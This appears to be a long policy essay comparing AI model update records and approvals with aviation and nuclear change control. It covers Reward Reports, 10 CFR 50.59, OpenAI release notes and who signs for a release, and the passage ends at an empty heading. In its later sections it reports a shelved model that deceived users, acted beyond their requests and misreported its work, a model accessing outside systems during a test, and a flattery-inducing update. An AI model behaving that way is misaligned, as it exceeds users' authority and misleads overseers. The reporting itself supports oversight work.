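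Unlike aviation and nuclear records, each FeedbackLog record begins with the team asking someone for feedback. This is a weakness because most people who complain about a chatbot do so without being asked, as pilots and nuclear workers do when they report a problem. A developer could fix this by allowing "unprompted" as an answer to how the feedback arrived.

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document that starts from the developer's aims. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, optimisation goals, relations with stakeholders, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. The developer states which measures go into the reward signal, which others staff will watch, what has gone wrong in similar systems, and when the reward function will be in force.

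The maintenance section makes the report a continuing record. The developer sets a schedule for revisiting the report and names events that would require an earlier update, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold or a request from a stakeholder group with the power to demand an audit. A change log records each update, its date, and the reason for it in light of earlier reports. Gilbert and colleagues call this log the key difference between their proposal and other documentation for machine learning.

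A written prediction records what staff expected before they knew the outcome. Suppose a company gives user approval half the weight in its reward signal because it expects users to approve of helpful answers, and it decides to monitor flattery. If flattery then rises, staff have to address the failed expectation in the next entry, and nobody can pretend the company never had it. FeedbackLogs record the starting point but have no field for a prediction.

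Reward Reports can also cover systems that don't use reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) argues that it is useful to think of any system in these terms if it takes in data from its surroundings to serve its designers' ends. Gilbert and colleagues also want developers to track changes in the world around the system. For example, chatbots have affected web search and the way people write, so a report may need updating even if developers haven't changed the model.

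The researchers' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 with a way for users to flag biased or inappropriate replies. They prepared the report with help from the chatbot's designers and used it to raise questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. Because the researchers invented the format themselves, the example doesn't show that a developer would keep such a report current without their help.

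The change log, one of the ten fields, covers what changed, when and why. The evaluation section adds measured effects, and a reader can compare successive reports to see the system before and after a change. The first section names the organisation responsible for the system, but the format has no place to sign for an individual change.

### What developers publish

A developer's release notes are the closest public record to a maintenance log, but their purpose is to tell customers what is new. OpenAI presumably has much fuller records that it does not publish. Aircraft records are not public either, but the owner, the FAA and the next buyer can see them, while chatbot users usually have only the release notes.

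OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September and October 2026 consist mostly of new features, such as flashcards, locked chats and a new way to pay in Vietnam. Behaviour changes appear mainly in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and OpenAI's *Release notes* page has newer entries up to mid-November. The following counts are generous, because they accept vague answers and treat users' choices as a kind of feedback:

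| OpenAI entry | Fields filled | Besides the change and its date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Pro update, October 2026 | 2 | Nothing |
| Retirement of older voice modes, November 2026 | 5 | Users, what they chose, reason |
| Permissions for health data, September 2026 | 5 | Users, what they chose, reason |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | 4 | Users, reason |
| GPT-5.2 thinking time, January–February 2026 | 5 | Users, what they preferred, reason |
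| Withdrawal of an o4-mini update, June 2025 | 4 | Reason, measured effect |

None of these entries names a person who did or approved the work, and none lists a rejected option.

The health entry shows that users' behaviour can prompt a change even when nobody has complained. For new connections to health data, ChatGPT now follows each user's general setting for plugins. By default, that setting lets ChatGPT use the data when relevant without asking each time, except for sensitive actions. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of health users had already chosen to allow this. Up to 30% had not, and the entry gives no reason for making their preference the one that takes extra clicks. A field for rejected options would have been a natural place for one.

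The entry on thinking time comes closest to a maintenance record. GPT-5.2 Thinking let users choose how long the model reasoned before it answered. On January 10, OpenAI lowered two of the levels, Standard and Light, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also lowered the Extended level by mistake. On February 3 it reduced Standard again "based on testing", and the next day it restored Extended, 25 days after the error. The entry gives the dates, the reason and the mistake, but OpenAI did not publish the size of any reduction. A business customer whose results got worse in January therefore could not work out how much less the model had been reasoning.

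Other entries describe the intended result but not the work done. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had made GPT-5.5 Instant "easier to read" and "more natural in everyday conversations". If a mechanic wrote that an aircraft now stops more smoothly, without mentioning the brakes, the entry would fail the FAA's test. In its March 2026 note on GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI attributed changes in tone and relevance to user feedback but did not describe how it collected the feedback or how many people gave it. A January 2026 note is a little better because its title shows that OpenAI changed the system prompt, but it does not include the new wording.

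OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers is slightly more structured. It labels entries with the date, the type of change, the models involved and the address software uses to reach them. These labels make it easier to find every change to one model, and a log of feedback-driven updates could use them too, but they don't give the reasons for a change.

### Public input on the Model Spec

OpenAI published a much fuller account when it asked the public about its Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant looked at five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the right behaviour, ranked four possible responses to each and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Spec itself.

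OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends partly on which model did the ranking, because much of the Spec is open to interpretation.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed edits. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and checked whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, a human reader cannot handle a much larger survey.

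OpenAI staff then decided which proposals to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI adopted a clarification about political content but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI had reasons to look beyond the survey, because participants judged one conversation at a time and had no occasion to consider whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, or how to protect children if the model wrote erotica. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

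This account fills seven of the ten fields. It covers whom OpenAI consulted and how, what those people wanted, the options and the reasons, and it credits the researchers by name. The release notes give the date of the revised Spec, September 12, 2025, and some of the changes. They don't list the "several other improvements" based on public input, so a reader has to combine the two pages. The missing fields are the approver, the measured effect, and a comparison of the system before and after.

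The effect is missing partly because OpenAI had changed a document and not yet a model. In aviation terms, it had revised the drawings but had not yet altered the aircraft. OpenAI later measured how well its models follow the Spec and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. A new sentence in the Spec may therefore have little effect on behaviour until a later training run, and perhaps not much then. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a process for changing individual parts of the Spec in response to feedback and experience. A log of feedback-driven updates would need separate, linked entries for the change to the rule and the change to the model.

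### A complete entry

An AI developer could fill all ten fields without writing very much. The following imaginary entry deals with a chatbot that left out warnings about drug interactions:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | Added 1,200 expert answers (dataset version 14) and trained further from checkpoint 31. Prompt and filters unchanged. |
| Date | Training finished 3 March. Release to all users 9 March. |
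| Who did the work | Name of the lead engineer |
| Who approved it | Name, role and signature |
| Who gave feedback, and how | 400 users, unprompted. Three pharmacists, who reviewed 50 conversations at the company's request. |
| What they wanted or reported | Warnings missing, most often for blood thinners |
| Options considered | A new sentence in the system prompt. Rejected because it added warnings to answers about vitamins. |
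| Reason for the choice | The behaviour specification, version 8, requires these warnings. |
| Measured effect | Missing warnings fell from 1 in 40 test questions to 1 in 1,500. Answers became 4% longer. |
| State before and after | Links to full test results for checkpoints 31 and 32 |

Software could fill in the dates, version numbers and test results. A person would have to write the lines about the pharmacists and the rejected prompt, preferably while those involved still remembered the details.

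## Deciding how much review a change needs

Before making the decision recorded in an entry like that one, a developer has to choose how closely to examine the proposed change, because it cannot give every new sentence in a system prompt the attention it gives a retrained model. Aviation and nuclear power both sort changes by how they might affect safety, and the people proposing a change usually do the first sorting.

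### Repairs that create something new

Maintenance returns a machine to a condition that a regulator has already accepted, and few feedback-driven updates do that. Restarting a crashed server does, and so does a complete rollback. But a prompt edit or a training run produces a system that nobody has used before, even if the aim was to correct a fault. In the drug-warning example, the imaginary developer wanted its chatbot to follow the specification again, but the new weights also made an unrequested change by lengthening answers by 4%.

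Under 10 CFR 50.59, the NRC defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will be carried out. A design function is a job that the plant's safety report relies on. According to the NRC's inspection manual, it includes conditions such as how fast the equipment must respond. The definition depends on effects, so the motive doesn't matter. If retraining could affect whether a chatbot warns people about dangerous drug combinations, it would count as a change under this definition even if the release notes called it a bug fix.

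Like-for-like swaps are harder to classify. When the NRC revised the rule in 1999, some commenters argued that a replacement part should need review only if its characteristics differed from those in the safety report. An AI developer makes a similar swap when it moves the same weights to new serving software. That may be maintenance, but software that computes faster and less precisely can change some answers, so the developer would have to test whether the old and new software are equivalent.

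### Minor and major alterations

US aviation rules class an alteration as major if it might appreciably affect weight, balance, structural strength, performance, engine operation, flight characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. It is also major if a mechanic cannot do it by accepted practices or elementary operations. All other alterations are minor, as are any already listed in the aircraft's specifications.

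A minor alteration needs a log entry and technical data acceptable to the FAA, while a major one needs FAA-approved data and the separate form. An extra fuel tank is clearly a major alteration because it affects weight and balance. The word "might" in the definition means an installer cannot call the tank minor just because it will probably make little difference. "Appreciably" is vaguer, and the definition gives no numerical threshold for it.

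A developer could copy this approach by listing the qualities that matter in its system, such as accuracy, privacy and refusal of dangerous requests, and treating an update as major if it might appreciably affect any of them. Almost every training run would then be major, so two classes are too few to rank training runs. The nuclear criteria are more useful because they separate different kinds of harm.

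### 10 CFR 50.59, step by step

The rule dates from 1962. Before the 1999 revision, a plant needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", and people called such a change an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC dropped that term because it led people to confuse whether a change is safe with whether the agency has to review it. The current rule deals only with the second question.

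The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) describes four steps. In the applicability review, staff check whether a more specific regulation governs the change and whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. If it would alter them, the plant needs a licence amendment regardless of the other answers.

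Staff then screen the change by deciding whether it could adversely affect a design function. If it could not, it "screens out" and needs no further evaluation, but staff must still document why, with more detail for more important changes. In the inspector general's example, a plant wanted to install a flood outlet device that would affect equipment for shutting the reactor down safely. Staff screened the change and concluded it did not need an evaluation. NRC inspectors later read the screening record and agreed.

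A change that does not screen out gets a written evaluation against eight criteria. The plant needs a licence amendment first if the change would:

1. make an accident analysed in the safety report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
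5. create the possibility of a different type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
8. depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety report

If the answer to any of the questions is "yes", the plant must ask the NRC for approval. The NRC then announces the request, members of the public can ask for a hearing, and agency staff explain in writing why they approve or refuse it. While it waits, the plant can sometimes install new equipment at its own risk, as long as installing and testing it do not themselves require approval, but it cannot put the equipment into use. Similarly, an AI developer could train a new model before a review and release it afterwards.

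The rule also covers tests and experiments that the safety report does not describe. By the same principle, an AI developer would have to review a new version before testing it on a small share of users.

Finally, the plant keeps the written evaluation, including its reasons for concluding that the change did not need a licence amendment. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation, although the agency decided in 2016 to stop reviewing these reports. The plant must keep records of changes to the facility until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes and experiments for five years.

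### How many changes reach the regulator

In 2015, NRC staff estimated that plants carried out about 475 screenings a year for each reactor, which led to about five evaluations. That is about one evaluation for every 95 screenings. The staff also estimated that plants requested about one licence amendment per site every ten years because of the 50.59 criteria alone. A site can have more than one reactor, so the proportions depend on its size:

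| Over ten years | One-reactor site | Two-reactor site |
|---|---|---|
| Screenings | 4,750 | 9,500 |
| Evaluations | 50 | 100 |
| Amendments on these criteria | 1 | 1 |
| Amendments as a share of evaluations | 2% | 1% |
| Amendments as a share of screenings | 0.02% | 0.01% |

Plants also request amendments for other reasons, such as altering technical specifications, so the regulator sees more changes than this. The estimates alone are not enough to tell whether the figures are low because most changes are harmless, because engineers redesign changes until they stay within the criteria, or because evaluators answer "no" too readily.

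An AI developer should not expect to exempt 99% of its updates from further review at the screening stage, because few training runs have effects as contained as those of a change to one part of a reactor.

Even experienced people have trouble with the threshold. NRC staff told the inspector general that the industry's guidance did not clearly define "more than minimal", though the NRC official in charge of the process considered the guidance the best in existence. One inspector with over ten years' experience went back to the original rulemaking documents to work out what the phrase meant.

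The NRC's 2026 proposal would let a plant assess the first two criteria numerically, by estimating how much a change raises the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core or of a large early release of radioactivity. The plant would still have to preserve safety margins and layers of protection, and it could keep using engineering judgment instead of numerical estimates. Public comments were due by August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). As of July, the agency planned to publish the final version on December 29, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

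### San Onofre

The best-known dispute over the rule concerns San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California. Its owner, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in Unit 2 in January 2010 and in Unit 3 a year later. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them, making steam that drives the turbine.

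Edison concluded from a 50.59 evaluation that installing the new generators required amendments only to some related technical specifications, including those for tube inspection and repair. The NRC approved amendments to the technical specifications in June 2009. Its inspectors also reviewed the 50.59 evaluation for Unit 2 and found nothing wrong with it.

On January 31, 2012, a tube in Unit 3 began to leak, and operators quickly shut the reactor down. Edison estimated that the release gave a member of the public at most about one two-millionth of the annual dose limit. But inspections found that more than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had been rubbing against each other, as had two in Unit 2. A design error had made the flow of water and steam inside the generators harsher than engineers expected, which contributed to the vibration and rapid wear. In June 2013, Edison announced it would close both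 reactors permanently.

*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation Event* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), the NRC's review, concluded that the 50.59 rule was still adequate, even for large and complex replacements. Nobody had recognised the design error, so the 50.59 evaluation could not have considered it. Under the industry guidance, engineers must establish that a change is safe and effective before they use 50.59 to decide whether it needs an amendment. The NRC cited Edison for failing to meet a separate requirement to verify the design.

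Edison had switched computer programs for some calculations, but in its written evaluation it assessed the switch as an adjustment to the old method. The NRC treated this as a minor violation because there was no reasonable likelihood that the switch would ever have needed approval. The inspector general also reported that the screening did not mention the replacement's changes to at least 14 methods listed in the safety report. NRC follow-up inspections still supported Edison's conclusion that it did not need a further amendment.

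But the environmental group Friends of the Earth had argued in 2012 that Edison broke the rule by replacing the generators without an amendment. Utility Dive reported that a former NRC official told the inspector general an amendment review might have uncovered the flaw. The official may be right, since a second group of engineers sometimes catches what the first group missed. If a rule requires the regulator's review only when the plant's own analysis shows a problem, changes with problems the plant missed will go ahead without that review.

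AI developers are especially exposed to this weakness because training often has unpredicted side effects. They need to test an update before deciding how much review it needs, and the tests have to cover more than the fault the update is meant to fix.

In the argument over computer programs, NRC staff in 1997 rejected comparisons between results from two different methods. A plant had to use the same valid method to analyze the situation before and after the change, so that any difference came from the change. AI developers face the same problem when they replace a safety test, or the model that grades the answers, at the same time as the system under test. If the score improves, the new grader may just be more lenient. Developers can check for this by running the new test or grader on the old version as well.

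### Changes approved in advance

For medical devices that contain AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead authorise changes in advance. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will control them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without submitting the device again.

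FDA guidance from December 2024 divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, judge its performance and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks, including how the modifications affect each other and what their combined effect is.

A hypothetical program flags possible strokes on brain scans, and radiologists report that it misses strokes on images from a new scanner. The program's plan might allow retraining on those images if the new version still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. If the new version finds only 94%, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Teaching the program to detect tumours would need a new submission because that is a different use.

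The nuclear rule applies even to changes nobody foresaw, while a change control plan covers only those the manufacturer described. Plans are therefore harder to use for user complaints, which are often unexpected. But a manufacturer can plan for a source of feedback without knowing what it will contain. For example, the stroke plan could permit monthly retraining on radiologists' corrections, as long as every version passes the same tests. No test set could cover a chatbot's uses as thoroughly, because there are so many.

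Advance approval also suits frequent releases. A developer that released a new checkpoint every five hours would make about 1,750 changes a year, far too many for a committee to discuss one by one.

The NRC has proposed a similar approach. Plants could change some calculation methods without asking the agency first, if they follow an agency-approved programme for checking that their models are credible. The agency would approve the checking process and leave individual models to the plant, though each method would still need a process tailored to it. The NRC cites FDA guidance on the credibility of computer models as a precedent, but that guidance is separate from the FDA's change control plans.

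### Substantial modification in Europe and California

The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include AI for selecting job applicants and AI in some regulated products, to pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

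If a system continues to learn after release, the provider can describe future changes and their effects in its technical documentation. Changes within that description do not count as substantial modifications. The documentation must also record relevant changes over the system's life, and the provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation is close to a maintenance record, though it does not have to identify the users whose complaints prompted a change.

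Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone them, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2, 2025, including keeping technical documentation up to date.

A chatbot for general use is not automatically high-risk, so many feedback-driven updates fall outside the modification rule. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, another company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses enough computing power, with an indicative threshold of one third of that used to train the original. A short training run with a badly chosen reward signal could change a model's behaviour everywhere and still fall well below this threshold.

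California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The report includes details such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A system card, the document many developers publish about a new model's tests and risks, can serve as the report.

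SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is big enough to report. Outsiders can at least read and criticise this test. But the law requires only disclosure, so even a substantial modification does not need the state's permission. A reactor owner also judges whether its own changes cross a threshold, but it uses criteria that the NRC wrote.

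### Two updates in a nuclear-style screen

Suppose that business customers complain about long answers and a developer adds this sentence to the system prompt: "Keep answers short unless the user asks for detail." In a separate update, it starts to use thumbs-up ratings as a reward signal. The NRC wrote its criteria for reactors, so applying them here takes some loose translation:

| Question | Prompt edit | New reward signal |
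|---|---|---|
| Does another rule already require a review? | Probably not | Possibly, if the law treats it as a substantial modification |
| Could it harm a function people rely on? | Yes, a short answer may leave out a warning | Yes, potentially any function |
| Could known failures become more common or more harmful? | Test warnings and other safety advice | Test every important function |
| Could it create a new kind of failure? | Unlikely | Plausibly, since the model may learn new ways to please people |
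| Could it cross a fixed limit? | Only if there is a limit for missing warnings | Yes, including limits on dangerous help |
| Does it change the method of evaluation? | No | It may, if ratings also help decide whether to release the model |

Although the prompt edit is only one sentence long, it still needs evaluation. The developer would have to test whether the model still gives warnings, but could reasonably skip tests of its ability to help with a cyberattack. The reward signal needs a much broader evaluation.

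The last row is easy to overlook. If a developer trains a model to win thumbs-up ratings and then uses thumbs-up ratings to judge it, good ratings are no longer independent evidence that the model improved. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, had some of this problem because it added a reward signal based on users' ratings.

The table also doesn't show how hard it is to identify the functions an edit could harm. It lists warnings under the prompt edit because drug interactions are a running example here, but an engineer who has read only complaints about length has no particular reason to think of them. A nuclear engineer can look up which functions the safety report describes. Under the NRC's manual, a part missing from the report still matters if changing it could harm a function that is in the report. A sentence in a system prompt resembles such a part, but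 most of the functions it could harm are not written down anywhere comparable. Without a list, an engineer editing the prompt can screen out almost every edit because no function comes to mind, or almost none because any function might suffer.

"More than minimal" also needs a starting rate. Suppose the chatbot leaves out a necessary warning once in 1,500 answers, and the prompt edit doubles that to once in 750. In 15,000 test questions for each version, the developer should expect about 10 failures before and 20 after. The random variation in the difference is roughly

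√(10 + 20) ≈ 5.5 failures,

so the expected increase of 10 is less than two standard deviations. Even a doubling could pass for chance in a test of that size. With 150,000 questions for each version, the expected increase would be 100 and the random variation about 17, which would make the problem obvious.

### What could stand in for the safety report

A behaviour specification is a natural starting point, but it usually does not state how often the model fails, what harm follows, or which safeguards prevent it. A system card has more evidence, and may include results from tests for dangerous capabilities, false statements and harmful advice. However, it generally describes the model at release, and a developer may change the prompt or retrain the model several times before publishing another card. Many cards also report a test score without explaining what would go wrong if the score fell.

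A safety case fits better, because it is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and rail have used safety cases for decades. A safety case might include the claim that a model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon because it refuses nearly all such requests and a separate filter catches most of the rest. Anyone who proposes to weaken the filter can find the claim that depends on it, so the change can be screened against that claim.

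AI safety cases tend to concentrate on catastrophes, and a missing drug warning would probably not appear in one. The developer could add a list of important functions, each with a test, the current failure rate and the largest increase it will accept without further review. Unlike a nuclear plant, which cannot cause accidents to test its equipment, the developer can run 15,000 trials to measure how often a function fails. Software can run the tests on every proposed update, including small ones that a busy engineer might be tempted to approve without checking. But the list would contain only the functions that someone thought of, and the developer would have to keep it current, which Millstone failed to do with its safety report.

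It would also need a fixed reference version. Under 50.59, each accepted change counts as part of the safety report when the next one is judged, so the baseline moves. Suppose a developer treats any relative rise of up to 5% in the rate of missing warnings as minimal. Twenty successive updates could each stay within that limit and together multiply the rate by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. The developer would catch this by comparing every update with both the current version and the last fully evaluated one.

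## Who signs for a change

After a change passes review, someone has to take responsibility for putting it into use. In aviation, one person does this, and their signature stays in the record. AI developers usually leave the decision to a group of leaders. They also use "signing" to mean a mathematical check on files, which does not involve anyone's judgment.

### What a mechanic's signature covers

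In the imaginary tyre entry, J. Ortiz's signature approves the aircraft for return to service "only for the work performed" (§ 43.9 in eCFR), so it covers the tyre but not the engine. The certificate number lets anyone check that Ortiz had the authority to approve that kind of work. That authority can be narrow, as with a private pilot, who can approve simple upkeep only if they did it themselves.

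A workshop can sign a separate release form for engines, propellers and parts. Under the FAA's guidance, the signer is responsible for making sure the work was correct. But the form doesn't approve the part for any particular aircraft, so the installer still has to decide whether it belongs there. AI developers could apply the same limit to their approvals, because a filter approved for a coding tool may be wrong for a medical chatbot.

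The FAA can also suspend or revoke a signer's certificate for a fraudulent or intentionally false entry, and it can act against careless work. A mechanic without a certificate can't approve work for any employer, so the penalty is worse than losing one job.

L. Brandt fitted the tyre and Ortiz approved it. The rules allow this because someone with the skill to do the work may not have the authority to approve it. Under part 43, reproduced in *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration*, someone without a certificate can do the work if a certificated supervisor personally watches as much of it as necessary and is available in person for questions. Approval may therefore come on a later date than the work. It may not be an independent check, since Ortiz may have directed Brandt's work.

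### The second inspector

eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* requires each airline's manual to list the jobs that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts. An inspector must check each of these jobs. Under § 121.371, the inspector cannot be the person who did the work, must have the right certificate, training and authorisation, and must work under an inspection unit.

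Section 121.369 also protects the inspector's decision. Only a supervisor in the inspection unit, or someone senior enough to run both inspection and maintenance, may overrule it, so a maintenance manager with a late aircraft can't. An executive who runs both could still make a bad decision. Had OpenAI given its testers this protection, a product manager could not have overruled those who doubted the April 2025 update, but the company's leaders still could have.

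Twin-engine airliners on routes far from a diversion airport require a further precaution. If one mechanic makes the same mistake on both engines, the second engine is no longer a backup. Airlines must therefore avoid working on two similar critical systems during one maintenance visit. If they can't, they must use different mechanics or have a second qualified person directly supervise the one doing both jobs, and someone must test the result.

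AI developers have a similar problem when one engineer retrains a model and also adjusts the filter meant to catch its mistakes. If the engineer has misunderstood which drug combinations are dangerous, the model and the filter may both fail on the same question. Two reviewers who rely on the same test set could also miss the same errors.

### How an inspector refuses

eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of records for inspections*, § 43.11, requires an inspector to sign an entry when disapproving an aircraft as well as when approving one. The entry gives the type and extent of the inspection, the date, the aircraft's total time in service and the inspector's certificate number. When the aircraft is unairworthy, the inspector also certifies that the owner has received a list of "discrepancies and unairworthy items", which the inspector must sign and date.

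The inspector's list of faults implies that everything else the inspector examined was airworthy, according to the FAA, so leaving out a fault is a serious error. An inspector who stops before finishing should record that in the entry, because a later reader could otherwise mistake an unexamined part for a sound one.

A signed refusal that lists what was wrong is useful to AI developers because a refused update often comes back in a modified form. Without the list, the next reviewer might check only the fault that the team remembers fixing. The signed refusal also makes it harder for the team to keep asking different reviewers until one agrees.

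### Sign-off in a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants separate the same roles, but put less weight on a personal certificate. The federal quality-assurance rules for reactors require someone other than the worker to inspect work that affects safety. Some jobs have hold points, where work must stop until a designated person consents to continue. A different engineer or group must check that a design is adequate, though they may work for the same organisation as the designer. Quality-assurance staff must be independent enough of cost and schedule to raise problems.

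Operators at a reactor's controls hold personal NRC licences, but the engineers who prepare and review a 50.59 evaluation generally don't. They answer to the company that holds the plant's licence. After San Onofre, for example, the NRC cited the company.

AI developers are closer to this arrangement than to aviation's, since no government certifies the engineers who release models. They could still adopt hold points, such as a release script that pauses after training until a tester outside the training team approves the results.

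### Three meanings of "signed"

An AI developer might call a release "signed off" because a manager approved it, a committee agreed to launch it, or software cryptographically signed the files.

| Kind of signing | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Named approval | A particular person accepted responsibility for a stated change | Whether they examined it carefully |
| Committee decision | The organisation accepted the risks under its own process | Who disagreed, and whether later edits need another decision |
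| Cryptographic signature | Someone with the secret key signed this exact file | Whether anyone tested it, and whether the service is running it |

To make a cryptographic signature, software runs the file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short string, typically 256 bits long. Changing even one weight produces a completely different string; the chance that an accidental change leaves a 256-bit string the same is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 10⁷⁷. The software then uses a secret key to compute a signature from the string, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that file.

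A digital signature is much stronger evidence than an ink signature that a file is unaltered. It is weak evidence that anyone approved the file, because an automated system may hold the key and sign whatever it receives. A thief who copies the key can also sign files, and the signature is equally valid whether the model is safe or dangerous.

Signatures and hashes work best together. A developer could list the hashes of the weights, system prompt, settings, tools and filters in one file, and the approver could sign that file. The approval would then apply only to that exact combination. If someone later changed the prompt, its hash would no longer match the one in the signed file, so nobody could pass off the old approval as covering the new version.

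### Who approves releases at AI developers

OpenAI's public documents assign decisions mostly to groups. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for highly capable models. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, that committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve the company's actions and can halt releases.

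OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks. The justification must include foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it, which is good practice for any approval. But the framework assigns legal responsibility to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, and names no individual who signs for a release.

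Smaller updates get less attention. When OpenAI releases an updated model, it may run "lighter-touch" tests to help decide whether it needs more safeguards or a revised risk report. For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI revises the report if it has reason to think that a change, such as further post-training, has seriously undermined the case for accepting the risks. The framework covers severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Most feedback-driven updates would risk far less harm than that, and neither framework identifies who approves them.

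Other developers' policies have also concentrated on severe risks. Twelve companies had published such policies when the evaluation organisation METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's 2025 policy was unusually specific in giving the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a model met its safety requirements. Google DeepMind's policy that year left the decision to an unnamed corporate governance body.

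eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. OpenAI also now halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm. As with an aircraft whose maintenance nobody has signed for, the process cannot continue unless someone takes responsibility for it.

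OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on these guidelines, another team member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then each have a veto. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly accountable for the safety case, and this counts in their performance review.

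Of these measures, the dissent report is closest to a second inspection, although aviation rules would also require the critic to work under a separate inspection unit. A bad performance review is a milder penalty than losing a certificate, because it may not follow the person to another company. The guidelines also apply to training runs, so they don't settle who signs for a prompt edit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with their own safeguards. Each stage could have its own approval, because a model that is safe enough for closely monitored staff may not be safe enough for the public.

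### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was due in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in October, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that Astra showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

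*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain also identified two evaluations on which Astra did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

This is good evidence that a developer can refuse to release a finished, commercially valuable model. The public explanation is also the start of a discrepancy list, with two specific faults and a baseline for each. A full list would add the model's scores, the scores OpenAI required, any tests that staff had not finished, and the signature of whoever refused the release. Jain explained the decision to the press, but that is different from signing for it. OpenAI may have a fuller record internally.

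### The Grok prompt change

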